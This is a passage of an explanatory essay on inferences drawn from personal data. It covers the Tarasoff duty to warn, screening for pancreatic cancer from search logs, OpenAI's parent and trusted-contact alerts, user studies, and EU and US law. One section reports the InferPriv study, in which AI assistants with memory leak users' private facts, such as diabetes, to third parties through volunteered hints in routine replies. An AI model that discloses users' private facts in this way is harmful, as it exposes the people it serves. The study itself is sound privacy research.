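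A duty to warn can override both confidentiality and someone's wish not to know. Its best-known source is a California case. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty rested on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a company that merely holds someone's data has no such relationship.

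In a clinic, these principles rarely conflict because the patient asks for the test and a counsellor can find out beforehand whether she wants the result. A person whose illness a company infers from her data has not asked for the analysis. If the company asks only the people it has flagged whether they want to know, they can tell from the question that it has inferred something about them. To avoid this, it would have to ask all its users before it ran the analysis.

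### Cancer in the search logs

A study of web searches shows what such a company might have to disclose. Pancreatic cancer is often fatal because doctors tend to find it late. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) investigated whether people's searches could reveal it earlier. Two of the three worked at Microsoft, and the study used US logs from its search engine, Bing, from October 2013 to May 2015. The logs identified each browser by a code and didn't include names.

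The researchers had no medical records, so they inferred the diagnoses too. They looked for queries such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" and found 3,203 users who had typed one. Of these, 1,072 had previously searched for a possible symptom, such as indigestion, itchy skin or dark urine. The comparison group was about three million users who had searched for such symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer. Nobody could confirm that the 1,072 were ill. However, more than 40 percent of the people who typed a diagnostic query searched for treatments in the following weeks, while 0.5 percent of the comparison group ever did.

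A program then learned which earlier searches distinguished the two groups, excluding data from the week before the diagnostic query. The number of different symptoms a person searched for was the best predictor. The order also mattered. A search for indigestion followed by one for abdominal pain was evidence of cancer, though indigestion alone was evidence against it. The program also used each person's probable age, which Bing had inferred.

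The area under the curve was 0.90, but an alert system should also avoid frightening healthy people, so the researchers set the program to flag very few of them. At the strictest setting, it would have correctly alerted 52 people and wrongly alerted 30. The other rows of the table apply the study's detection rates to the same users.

| Healthy users wrongly flagged | Cases found | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
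|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 52 | 30 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 89 | 303 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 185 | 3,025 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 391 | 30,250 | 1% |

The abstract reports a detection rate of 5 to 15 percent. The program lost little accuracy when it predicted earlier. Among users with long enough histories, at its strictest setting, the program found 7.1 percent of cases a week before the diagnostic query and 6.5 percent of cases 21 weeks before it.

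The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought that such low error rates would mislead patients and doctors. In *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017), he imagined 100,000 users, ten of whom had undetected cancer. If the program found 10 percent of cases and wrongly flagged one healthy person in 10,000, it would alert one ill person and about ten healthy ones. The study had a better ratio, 52 correct alerts to 30 false ones, because Gigerenzer used the second-strictest setting and assumed that one user in 10,000 was ill. In the study about one in 2,800 was ill, since everyone had searched for symptoms. With his users and the strictest setting, about one alert in three would be correct.

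The study's results may also be too favourable, because the researchers left out people who searched for pancreatic cancer without saying they had it. These people were the vast majority of the roughly 480,000 users who searched for the disease, and many were presumably worried or had a sick relative. The results were similar when the researchers ran the program on logs that included such people, but worse when they counted such people as healthy during training.

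It is also unclear how much an alert would help the people who are ill. Paparrizos and colleagues thought that earlier detection could raise five-year survival. Gigerenzer replied that survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. Someone who dies at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find the cancer at 64, but not if they find it at 67. Because of this lead-time bias, he wanted researchers to report deaths from the disease instead. Early surgery does help some patients, but no one can tell from the logs how many of the 52 it would have saved.

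### What the search company should do

At the strictest setting there are about 0.6 false alerts for each correct one, so alerting people is worthwhile if the benefit of early treatment to an ill person is more than 0.6 times the harm of a false alert to a healthy one. That harm includes weeks of fear and the scans needed to rule the disease out. At the loosest setting there are 77 false alerts for each correct one, so the benefit would have to be more than 77 times the harm. Paparrizos and colleagues recommended a calculation of this kind, and noted that alerts about vague symptoms such as nausea could do more harm than good.

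The calculation leaves out what people want. Some would accept many false alarms for a small chance of catching the disease, and others would rather not know. A company could ask every user in advance whether they want to hear about possible illnesses, and let them exclude particular ones. It would not have to score those who said no, so it would not hold findings that it may not share with them. This would extend tiered consent to cover disclosing conclusions as well as drawing them.

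The wording of an alert also matters. Paparrizos and colleagues suggested that a system could summarise a person's symptom searches as talking points for a doctor. This is gentler than a cancer warning and tells the person little beyond what they typed. But if the company shows the summary only to people it suspects of having cancer and hides the reason, the summary resembles Target's disguised coupons. If a person asks why it appeared, the company should answer truthfully and include the chance that the alert is wrong.

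The researchers also suggested alerting physicians separately from patients. Physicians could judge the evidence better, but they would know before their patients did and would have to decide whether to tell them. The search company would have to find out who each patient was, which the logs did not show.

Even an alert sent only to the user may reach someone else. The code in the logs identified a browser, so a family sharing one computer had a single history. A warning could reveal a parent's illness to a teenager, or lead the wrong parent to believe they were ill.

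People might also take the lack of an alert as a sign of good health. The strictest setting misses 95 percent of cases, so a person who gets no alert is almost as likely to be ill as before. A company offering such a service would have to make this clear, or some people would put off seeing a doctor.

If a company has to warn people only about illnesses it has found, it can avoid the duty by not looking. Requiring every search engine to screen its users for cancer seems too demanding, because search engines have not taken on a doctor's role and the benefit is unproven. But a company that does analyze identifiable users' data for signs of illness has started to act as a screening service and should accept some of the duties of one. Using a finding to sell advertisements while keeping it from the person would be worse than alerting her or never looking.

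### Facts that relatives share

People close to the data subject may have a claim to be told because the fact is also about them. One identical twin's genetic result also applies to the other, whereas for other relatives it changes a probability. Suppose a man's father had Huntington's disease and the man does not want to know whether he inherited it. His chance is 50 percent and his adult daughter's is 25 percent. If she takes the test and the result is positive, he almost certainly inherited it too.

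- If she has the gene, it almost certainly came through him, so his chance rises from 50 to nearly 100 percent.
- If she does not have it, his chance falls to about 33 percent, because a man without the gene is twice as likely to have an unaffected daughter as a man with it.

Her right to know therefore conflicts with his right not to know, whatever the clinic does. Even if she tells nobody, he may guess the result from her behaviour. It would be unfair to refuse her a test because of what it implies about him, since she also has decisions to make. The clinic can discuss with her how to keep the result from him, which is easier if she thinks about it before the test.

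A man with Huntington's disease refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about his diagnosis. She learned of it by accident after her child was born, later found that she had the gene, and sued, arguing that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the English High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality, but it found that they had done so acceptably, and she lost.

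Weighing the two interests is harder for a company that draws the inference itself. The doctors knew the father's diagnosis for certain and knew that his daughter was pregnant. A company that estimates a stranger's risk from a cousin's data usually does not know whether the estimate is right or whether the stranger would want to hear it, and it cannot ask without revealing that there is something to disclose.

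### Alerts to parents and trusted friends

People close to the data subject may also have a claim to be told because they can help. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than a billion weekly users by the company's count, and some of them mention suicide to it. In 2025 OpenAI began alerting some parents. By autumn 2026 it was inferring both users' ages and their distress, and the two kinds of inference had different consequences.

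OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, OpenAI's model considers how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about, and the age they give. OpenAI automatically moves people it judges to be under 18 to a version with stronger protections, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Adults it has misjudged can verify their age. OpenAI does not alert a parent based on the estimate alone, because it alerts only parents whose accounts are linked to their child's, and both must agree to the link.

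OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that a linked parent may receive an alert if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or behaviour that may indicate disordered eating, or if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported the addition of alerts about violence in July, and OpenAI announced those about eating disorders in August. The alert names the type of concern but does not include the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

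Adult ChatGPT users can choose one person to be alerted about a risk of suicide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact must accept the role. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then examine the case, within an hour if they can, and decide whether to send the contact a short message without details. OpenAI's instructions for parents do not mention giving teenagers this advance warning.

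It is less clear whether the company should call emergency services. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact them, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In later instructions, it tells parents to call emergency services themselves if they fear immediate danger. A company that makes the call must know where the person is, and may send police to someone who was writing a story. But doing nothing could be fatal, so a call is easier to justify when the danger is immediate and nobody closer can be reached.

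OpenAI's main argument for alerts is that an unnecessary conversation between a parent and child usually does less damage than a missed suicide risk. It accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. The parent can also do things that the company can't, such as staying with the child or removing pills from the house. Parents are responsible for their children, and most people accept that parents may know things about a 13-year-old that they have no right to know about an adult.

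The argument is weaker if the parent is part of the problem. A teenager may be in distress because a parent is violent or has rejected their sexuality. Even an alert without a transcript will lead that parent to ask what the teenager has been telling the chatbot. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so a teenager who is afraid of their parents can't name an aunt or a school counsellor instead. Ending the link also suggests to the parent that the teenager may be hiding something. Letting teenagers also choose another responsible adult would solve much of this problem.

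Alerts may also discourage people from confiding. A teenager who expects a parent to hear about a remark may say less to the chatbot, or open another account with a false age. It is hard to tell whether that would be worse for them, since some would talk to a person instead and others to nobody. Teenagers also lose privacy before any alert goes out, because company reviewers have to read what may be a very intimate conversation. Most people would probably prefer a human check to a message sent by a program alone, but it means strangers learn of the distress before the family does.

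Alerts about violence may go to the wrong person. The court in the *Tarasoff* case wanted to protect the intended victim, whereas OpenAI's alert goes to a parent, who may be able to stop the teenager but may also ignore the message. Alerts about eating often lack the urgency that justifies an immediate message about suicide, because a person can recover from many eating problems over months.

Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute in autumn 2026 suggested that ChatGPT seldom alerts parents. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for children. Its testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even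 when the tester claimed to be 13. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts counts messages, not people, and reviewers may have recognised some accounts as tests, so it does not show that OpenAI misses more than 99 percent of teenagers in danger. The institute also receives money from some of the companies it assesses. The results for new accounts are still worrying. Waiting for weeks of evidence reduces false alarms, but a teenager may be in danger on the first evening.

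Parents might also be reassured when they get no alert, as with the cancer alerts. Suppose that 1 percent of linked teenagers are in serious danger and OpenAI alerts the parents of a tenth of them. If a parent gets no alert, the chance that their child is in danger falls only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. A parent who stopped asking because no alert came would make the child less safe.

### Passing conclusions to companies

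Third parties usually have the weakest claim to an inferred fact, since it is not about them and they seldom want it in order to help the person it describes. People's reactions fit this view. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads someone's exported ChatGPT history and lists conclusions a language model could draw from it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each judged about 12 inferences about themselves, 215 in all. The users had picked half of these, and the tool had rated the other half as especially sensitive.

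Most participants were more curious than upset, with average ratings of 4.3 for interest and 1.7 for upset on a five-point scale. They rated 77 percent of the inferences accurate and their average comfort was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman had not expected to see a conclusion about her perseverance while studying and caring for someone, and said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles". So even people who are glad to see most of what a company could infer may want to choose what they see.

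The inferences that disturbed people most were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but not surprising. Participants objected to 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones. Their reactions differed greatly depending on who would use the inference.

| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort, out of 5 |
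|---|---|
| OpenAI, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside tools that act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants said they had chosen to deal with OpenAI and had accepted a bargain that did not include the others. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem. They were most protective of conclusions about their relationships, for which ratings averaged 3.1 for OpenAI and 2.1 for advertisers.

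Eighteen people are too few to show what the public thinks, and these were young, experienced with AI and willing to give a tool their whole chat history. They also rated hypothetical uses, and no advertiser received anything. Each recipient was paired with its own purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising. Still, the difference between OpenAI and the other recipients was the largest in these ratings. It also held among the nine participants most concerned about privacy, whose comfort with OpenAI averaged 3.6. The results support asking people's permission each time a company is about to share a conclusion about them with anyone outside it.

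### Clues in messages an assistant writes

A language model can also disclose a private fact while doing what its user asked. People now let AI assistants answer e-mails and book travel, and these assistants often keep a memory of earlier conversations. In *InferPriv* (October 2026), Huang, Fu and colleagues tested whether the assistants' replies reveal facts that the recipient does not need. They invented ten people and gave the assistant a memory of ordinary details about each, such as hobbies and shopping. To each memory they added three records pointing to one private fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, for instance from a hotel or a colleague arranging dinner. Another model, playing the recipient, read only the reply and guessed private facts about the sender.

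In one example, an assistant booking a hotel room for a person with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the person arranging the trip can infer that the guest has it.

Huang and colleagues ran each test with and without a request not to overshare sensitive information. They counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the private fact. The table shows how often a reply named the fact and, after adjusting for lucky guesses, how often the recipient's first guess was right.

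| Model | Named, ordinary instruction | Guessed, ordinary instruction | Named, told not to overshare | Guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

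With the extra instruction, three of the models almost never named the fact, but the recipient could still guess it in 13 to 21 percent of cases. With three guesses, the recipient succeeded in 16 to 25 percent. The instruction reduced the share of replies that met the user's real needs by at most 2.3 percentage points. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not help much either.

The gap partly reflects how the researchers defined naming a fact. They counted a reply as naming diabetes only if it contained a word such as "diabetic", so a message about carrying insulin counted only as a clue. Similarly, a request for a kosher meal did not count as naming Judaism. Many people would say such replies come close to stating the fact. The figures are also a worst case. The assistant wrote five replies to each message, and a case counted if any one of them was revealing. The recipient was a model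 instructed to look for private facts. A busy hotel clerk would not do that, but a company that stores such messages could later run the same kind of model on all of them.

Most of the clues came from favours that the assistant volunteered. Asking whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medicine, would serve the guest equally well. Huang and colleagues also suggested withholding memories that a task does not need, which would stop such clues from arising. They further suggested asking the user before sending a revealing message. This lets the user decide whether to disclose the secret, but only if the assistant points out what a recipient could infer. Reading the draft alone would often not be enough, since most of the rewrites in Wang and colleagues' experiment still gave the fact away.

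## Legal rights over inferred information

Someone who learns that a company has drawn a conclusion about them may want to see it, correct it, erase it or stop the company from using it. Whether they can usually depends on whether the law counts the conclusion as their personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition does not mention inferences, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide how far it extends. California's privacy law expressly mentions them. Both laws protect sensitive information, such as health information, more strictly, so it also matters whether an inferred fact counts as sensitive.

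### From residence permits to credit scores

The first case, *YS* (2014), came from the Netherlands, where immigration officials wrote an internal memo on each application for a residence permit. The memo contained facts about the applicant and the official's legal analysis of them. Three applicants asked to see their memos. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not, because it was information about how officials applied the law, not about the applicant. It added that people have a right of access so that they can check their data and have mistakes corrected, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis. The officials could therefore send a full summary of the facts and withhold the analysis. By the same logic, a shop would have to show a customer her purchases but not its conclusion that she was pregnant.

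Three years later the Court took a broader view. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam and asked the professional body for his script. It refused, saying the script contained no personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. Opinions and assessments qualify as well as facts, as long as they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. A supermarket's health score would qualify on all three grounds, since it describes the customer, the shop computes it to judge her, and it may change what she pays. The Court did not overrule *YS*, but after *Nowak* a company can hardly deny that a score attached to a known customer is her personal data.

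Nowak gained less than this suggests. He could not use the right of correction to improve his answers, because wrong answers accurately record what a candidate knew on the day. He could complain only of errors such as a mix-up of scripts or comments that misreported the examiner's view. The same limit is serious for statistical conclusions. In the earlier example, a customer who buys a certain product has a 25 percent chance of being ill. If she is healthy, she can demand that the shop correct a record stating that she is ill, but not one stating that she has a 25 percent chance of being ill. The second record is correct, because 25 percent is the rate among customers who buy the product, and an insurer could refuse to cover her because of that record.

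In *OT* (2022), the director of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to file a legally required declaration of private interests. The declaration had to include the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published declarations online. The Court held that publishing a partner's name amounts to processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the director's sexual orientation from it. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless the processing meets one of a short list of conditions, such as the person's explicit consent.

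The Court has since applied this reasoning to companies. In a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data on visits to other websites, it held that the rule applies even if the conclusion is false and even if the company was not trying to reach it. In 2024 it held that an online order for a medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else. A probable inference was enough, though the Court did not say how probable it had to be. A European shop that copied Target's pregnancy score would almost certainly need each customer's explicit consent.

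Two cases about credit scores decided how much a company must explain. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only computed scores and that the banks made the decisions. On that view, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not have applied to SCHUFA, or to the banks, which did not compute the scores. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

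In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak. When the customer asked how the agency had reached this result, it cited trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court held that the agency must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. Providing only a formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A suitable explanation might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that two years at the same address, instead of six months, would have led to approval. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which then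 weighs the two sides' interests. Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access in such cases.

### Where the EU's rights run out

The GDPR's other rights protect people less well against inferences than against misuse of the data they provide. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, called inferences "economy class" personal data. The right to take one's data to another company, for example, covers only data the person provided, so she can take her purchase history but not a score inferred from it. A person can demand erasure if the holder no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully, but not just because she dislikes a conclusion.

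She can also object to profiling. A company that profiles her for direct marketing must then stop, whatever its reasons. In other cases it may continue if it shows compelling grounds. A shopper could therefore end Target-style baby offers by objecting, while a lender might refuse a borrower's objection to being scored and give its reasons. The shopper and the borrower first have to know that the company has profiled them. The IAPP pointed out that a company may have no way to contact people it discovers through a friend's profile or in the background of a video. The GDPR requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from other sources, unless this would take disproportionate effort, and that exemption will often apply to people known only through others.

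Wachter, a legal scholar, and Mittelstadt argued from these limits that the Court had confined data protection law to the data that go into an analysis, so people could control the collection and processing of their data but had very little control over how a holder evaluated them. Anyone who disputed the evaluation had to rely on the law of the relevant sector, such as rules on examination appeals or insurance. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has weakened this claim, since a company must now reveal how it reached an automated decision, but the company does not have to show that its reasons were good. A lender that truthfully told an applicant it had turned her down because of her neighbourhood would have complied with the ruling.

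### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explained that, under one amendment, information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. The GDPR would then have stated that the same file may be personal data for one company but not for another. The Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 ruling in which, according to the IAPP, the EU's Court of Justice affirmed that data under a pseudonym can be personal data in some circumstances.

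This could have mattered greatly for inferences, because many advertising firms know people only by a code and score them under it. If such a firm could claim that it cannot identify anyone, the people it scores would have no right to see, correct or object to their scores, even though the firm could still use those scores to decide how to treat them. Much would then have depended on whether recognising the same person again counts as identifying them.

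A draft of the Commission's proposal that leaked shortly before publication would have limited the stricter protection for sensitive data to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have overridden *OT*. The published proposal kept the existing definition and added two exceptions. One would allow biometric checks that remain under the person's own control, such as unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. The other would cover sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training material despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its output.

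That safeguard does little about inference. It deals with sensitive facts already in the training data, but a language model can use general knowledge to work out a stranger's religion from a few remarks, so a developer would find no sensitive record to remove. Latvia raised another objection in comments that the Council of the EU collected in spring 2026, arguing that an exception for one technology undermines the principle that the GDPR treats all technologies alike.

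The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, rejected much of the plan. Their draft of February 2026 dropped the new definition of personal data. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed this and noted that a change to the rule on automated decisions appeared to have been dropped too. By May, three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms had been dropped, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU announced its final position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It also allows the use of sensitive data for biometric checks and AI training, with new safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia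 voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

The proposal can't become law until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position and negotiated with the Council. Parliament's first draft report appeared in July (Tar 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian campaign group noyb. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. That date may slip, because *Digital Omnibus*, published on December 7 by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a dispute within the largest party group had paused the talks. As of December 2026, the GDPR's definitions and the rulings based on them therefore remain unchanged. The new definition of personal data is unlikely to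 return unless Parliament insists on it.

### California and the states that followed

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the states have taken different approaches. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, intelligence, abilities and similar characteristics. Californians therefore did not need a court to decide whether a score is personal information, but the law covers an inference only if the business uses it to build a profile.

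The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to know what personal information a business has collected about them. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that this includes conclusions the business reached itself, whether from the consumer's purchases, data it bought or public records. The law does not normally protect public records, so a business may have to disclose a conclusion but not the record it came from. The opinion excludes inferences that are not used to profile the consumer, such as a full postal code that a company looks up to deliver a parcel.

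According to the Attorney General, a business may keep its algorithm secret as a trade secret but must normally tell consumers who ask what it has concluded about them. If it believes a conclusion is also a trade secret, it must prove this and explain its refusal to disclose it. The Attorney General's opinion is advisory, though courts usually give such opinions weight.

The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, while the right to know covers information *about* her. A Californian could thus learn that a shop thinks she is pregnant and have it erase her purchase records, but the shop may keep its inference. Rules for data brokers are stricter. Since August 2026, brokers must act on deletion requests that people make through a single state website, and must erase most inferences. They may soon be able to make the same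 inferences again. *Brokering Safety*, a law review article, argues that such rights fail because the law has given individuals a task that the brokers' systems make impossible. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* agrees and points out that these systems can reconstruct and predict information about people over time.

California also lets people limit how a company uses their sensitive information, but only if the company processes it to infer characteristics about them. A customer can make this request if a pharmacy uses their prescription to profile them, but not if it records the prescription only to fill it.

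Washington and Colorado have gone further by requiring consent. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, and its definition of "collect" includes inferring. The state's Attorney General gave the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy prediction score, as Target did. The score is health data under the act, although the toiletry purchases behind it are not. Colorado's rules have a separate category, "sensitive data inferences", for conclusions about matters such as religion, health or sexual orientation. A company may keep a general record of the websites a person visits without treating it as sensitive, but it normally needs her consent to infer her sexual orientation from it. A narrow exception covers inferences whose purpose would be obvious to a reasonable adult, if the company deletes them within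 24 hours and shares them with nobody. Colorado amended its law in 2025 to make precise location data sensitive regardless of what a company infers from them.

Speakers at a panel covered by StateScoop complained that state laws often leave inferences out of deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data, which is true of many states but too sweeping for those three. Minnesota also gives residents a right to contest decisions based on profiling. A resident who loses a loan, a home or a job this way can ask for the reason and, where feasible, learn what might have led to a different decision. They can also have wrong data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

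The table compares the EU's rules with those of California, the state with the longest experience.

| Question | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is an inference personal data? | Yes, if it relates to an identifiable person | Yes, if the business uses it to create a profile |
| May the person see it? | Yes, with an explanation if it led to an automated decision | Yes, though not the algorithm |
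| Correct it? | Errors of fact, but hardly a probability or an opinion | Inaccurate information, with the same difficulty about probabilities |
| Delete it? | If the holder no longer needs it or had no right to it | Usually only from data brokers |
| Stop its use? | Always for direct marketing, otherwise unless the holder has compelling grounds | Can stop its sale, and limit its use if it is sensitive |
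| Is it sensitive? | Yes, if others can deduce a listed trait, even indirectly | Yes, if it reveals a listed trait |

Rights that apply only on request leave it to each person to discover the problem. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) also raises the objection that people can't foresee what others will infer about them. California's access right partly answers this objection by letting people see the inferences afterwards, but that is too late for someone an insurer has already refused.

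### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right that would require companies to justify "high-risk" inferences before using them. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, as predictions and opinions are, and is used in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They took this description of the decision's effects from the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

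Target's pregnancy score would be high-risk in the first way, even if Target used it only to send coupons. A prediction that a job applicant will soon quit, made from their choice of browser, would be high-risk in the second way, although a browser reveals nothing intimate. A music service's guess that someone likes jazz, used to choose the next song, would not be high-risk in either way. The two tests together cover more than a list of sensitive subjects could, because the browser prediction can keep someone from being hired without involving any subject on such a list.

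A company that planned to draw a high-risk inference would first have to disclose:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Suppose an insurer wants to use the supermarket's health scores to refuse policies. First, it would have to justify judging people's health by their groceries, which many customers would find unacceptable however accurate the results. Second, it would have to justify using health to decide whom to insure. This would be easier, because illness is clearly relevant to the price of insurance, though a legislature might still decide that insurers should ignore it. Third, it would have to show that its method is accurate. In the earlier example, it could truthfully report that its rule classifies 94.7 percent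 of people correctly, even though three-quarters of the people it refused would be healthy. A regulator would therefore have to specify which figures companies disclose, above all the share of flagged people who really have the trait.

The second half of the right would let people challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A healthy customer could bring a medical certificate and have the insurer drop its conclusion. No certificate could refute a forecast that she will fall ill in ten years, but she could challenge the insurer's published reasons, for instance by showing that its data came from a different population. This would fill the gap that *Nowak* left, because a person who can't prove a probability wrong could still argue that the company should not have relied on it.

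Part of the idea already exists in law. Germany's data protection act allows credit scores only if the agency uses a recognised statistical method, and forbids scores based on address data alone. Such a rule would forbid the most common mistake in the study by Radway and colleagues, where a model sometimes treated neighbours' earnings as a person's own. But in the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice doubted whether Germany had the power to make this rule, because the GDPR leaves member states little room for rules of their own. Since January 2026, California has required companies to assess the risks before they use certain kinds of automated analysis, including some that infer a worker's or job applicant's abilities from systematic observation. Such an assessment resembles Wachter and Mittelstadt's disclosure, but the company writes it for itself and the state's privacy agency, and the people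 the company judges do not see it.

### Trade secrets, gaming and free expression

Wachter and Mittelstadt accepted that their proposed right would have to be balanced against other interests, including intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. They were particularly concerned about the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which they believed gives extensive protection to models, algorithms and even inferences.

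Companies have a real interest in keeping their scoring formulas secret. If a score adds a fixed number of points for each of 25 products to a starting value, the formula contains only 26 unknown numbers. Twenty-six customers with suitably different baskets could work it out by comparing their exact scores, and a competitor could pay them to do so. A company can prevent this by disclosing broad bands instead of exact scores. American credit scoring also suggests that disclosure and secrecy can be reconciled. Federal law entitles people to their scores and the main factors that lowered them, and the firms that produce the scores still keep their formulas secret. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a regulator or judge sees what the customer may not, deals with the remaining cases but takes time and money.

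Disclosure could also let people game the assessment. If applicants learned that their choice of browser counted, they would all install the favoured one, and the employer would lose a useful clue without getting better workers. This is a reason to disclose less about clues that are easy to fake, but a weak reason to keep factors such as unpaid debts secret, because people can improve those only by doing what the lender wants.

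Legal rights over inferences can conflict with free expression, because a conclusion about someone is also an opinion about them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. The Court treated creating and passing on information as speech. A company could likewise argue that a state may not require it to give reasons before forming a view of its customers. Vermont's law was unusually vulnerable because it singled out drug companies' marketing, so a rule that applied to all important decisions might survive. Such a rule would also regulate what a company does to a person, such as refusing a loan, more than what it thinks or publishes.

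In Europe the objection is strongest when applied to journalists and private individuals. A reporter who deduces from photographs that a president is hiding an illness should not have to file a justification first. The GDPR already requires member states to make exceptions for journalism, and it doesn't apply to purely personal activities. In Mainz's example, Tim works out his neighbour's politics from a pickup truck. The GDPR probably wouldn't apply to Tim as long as he kept the conclusion to himself. A right to reasonable inferences could have the same limits.

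Even with those exceptions, companies would be the first to judge their own work, as they already are when they decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Regulators could read only a fraction of the justifications. Publishing them would let consumer groups, journalists and competitors find the bad ones.

### Solove's dilemma

The right to reasonable inferences does not solve a problem in the rules on sensitive data. Solove, who had raised the problem in 2024, described it in October 2026 as a dilemma for privacy laws. If the laws ignore inference, their protection is easy to avoid, but if they count any sensitive information that others can infer, it covers almost everything. A summary on TeachPrivacy, the site of Solove's training company, calls sensitive data "a dead end" and its categories arbitrary.

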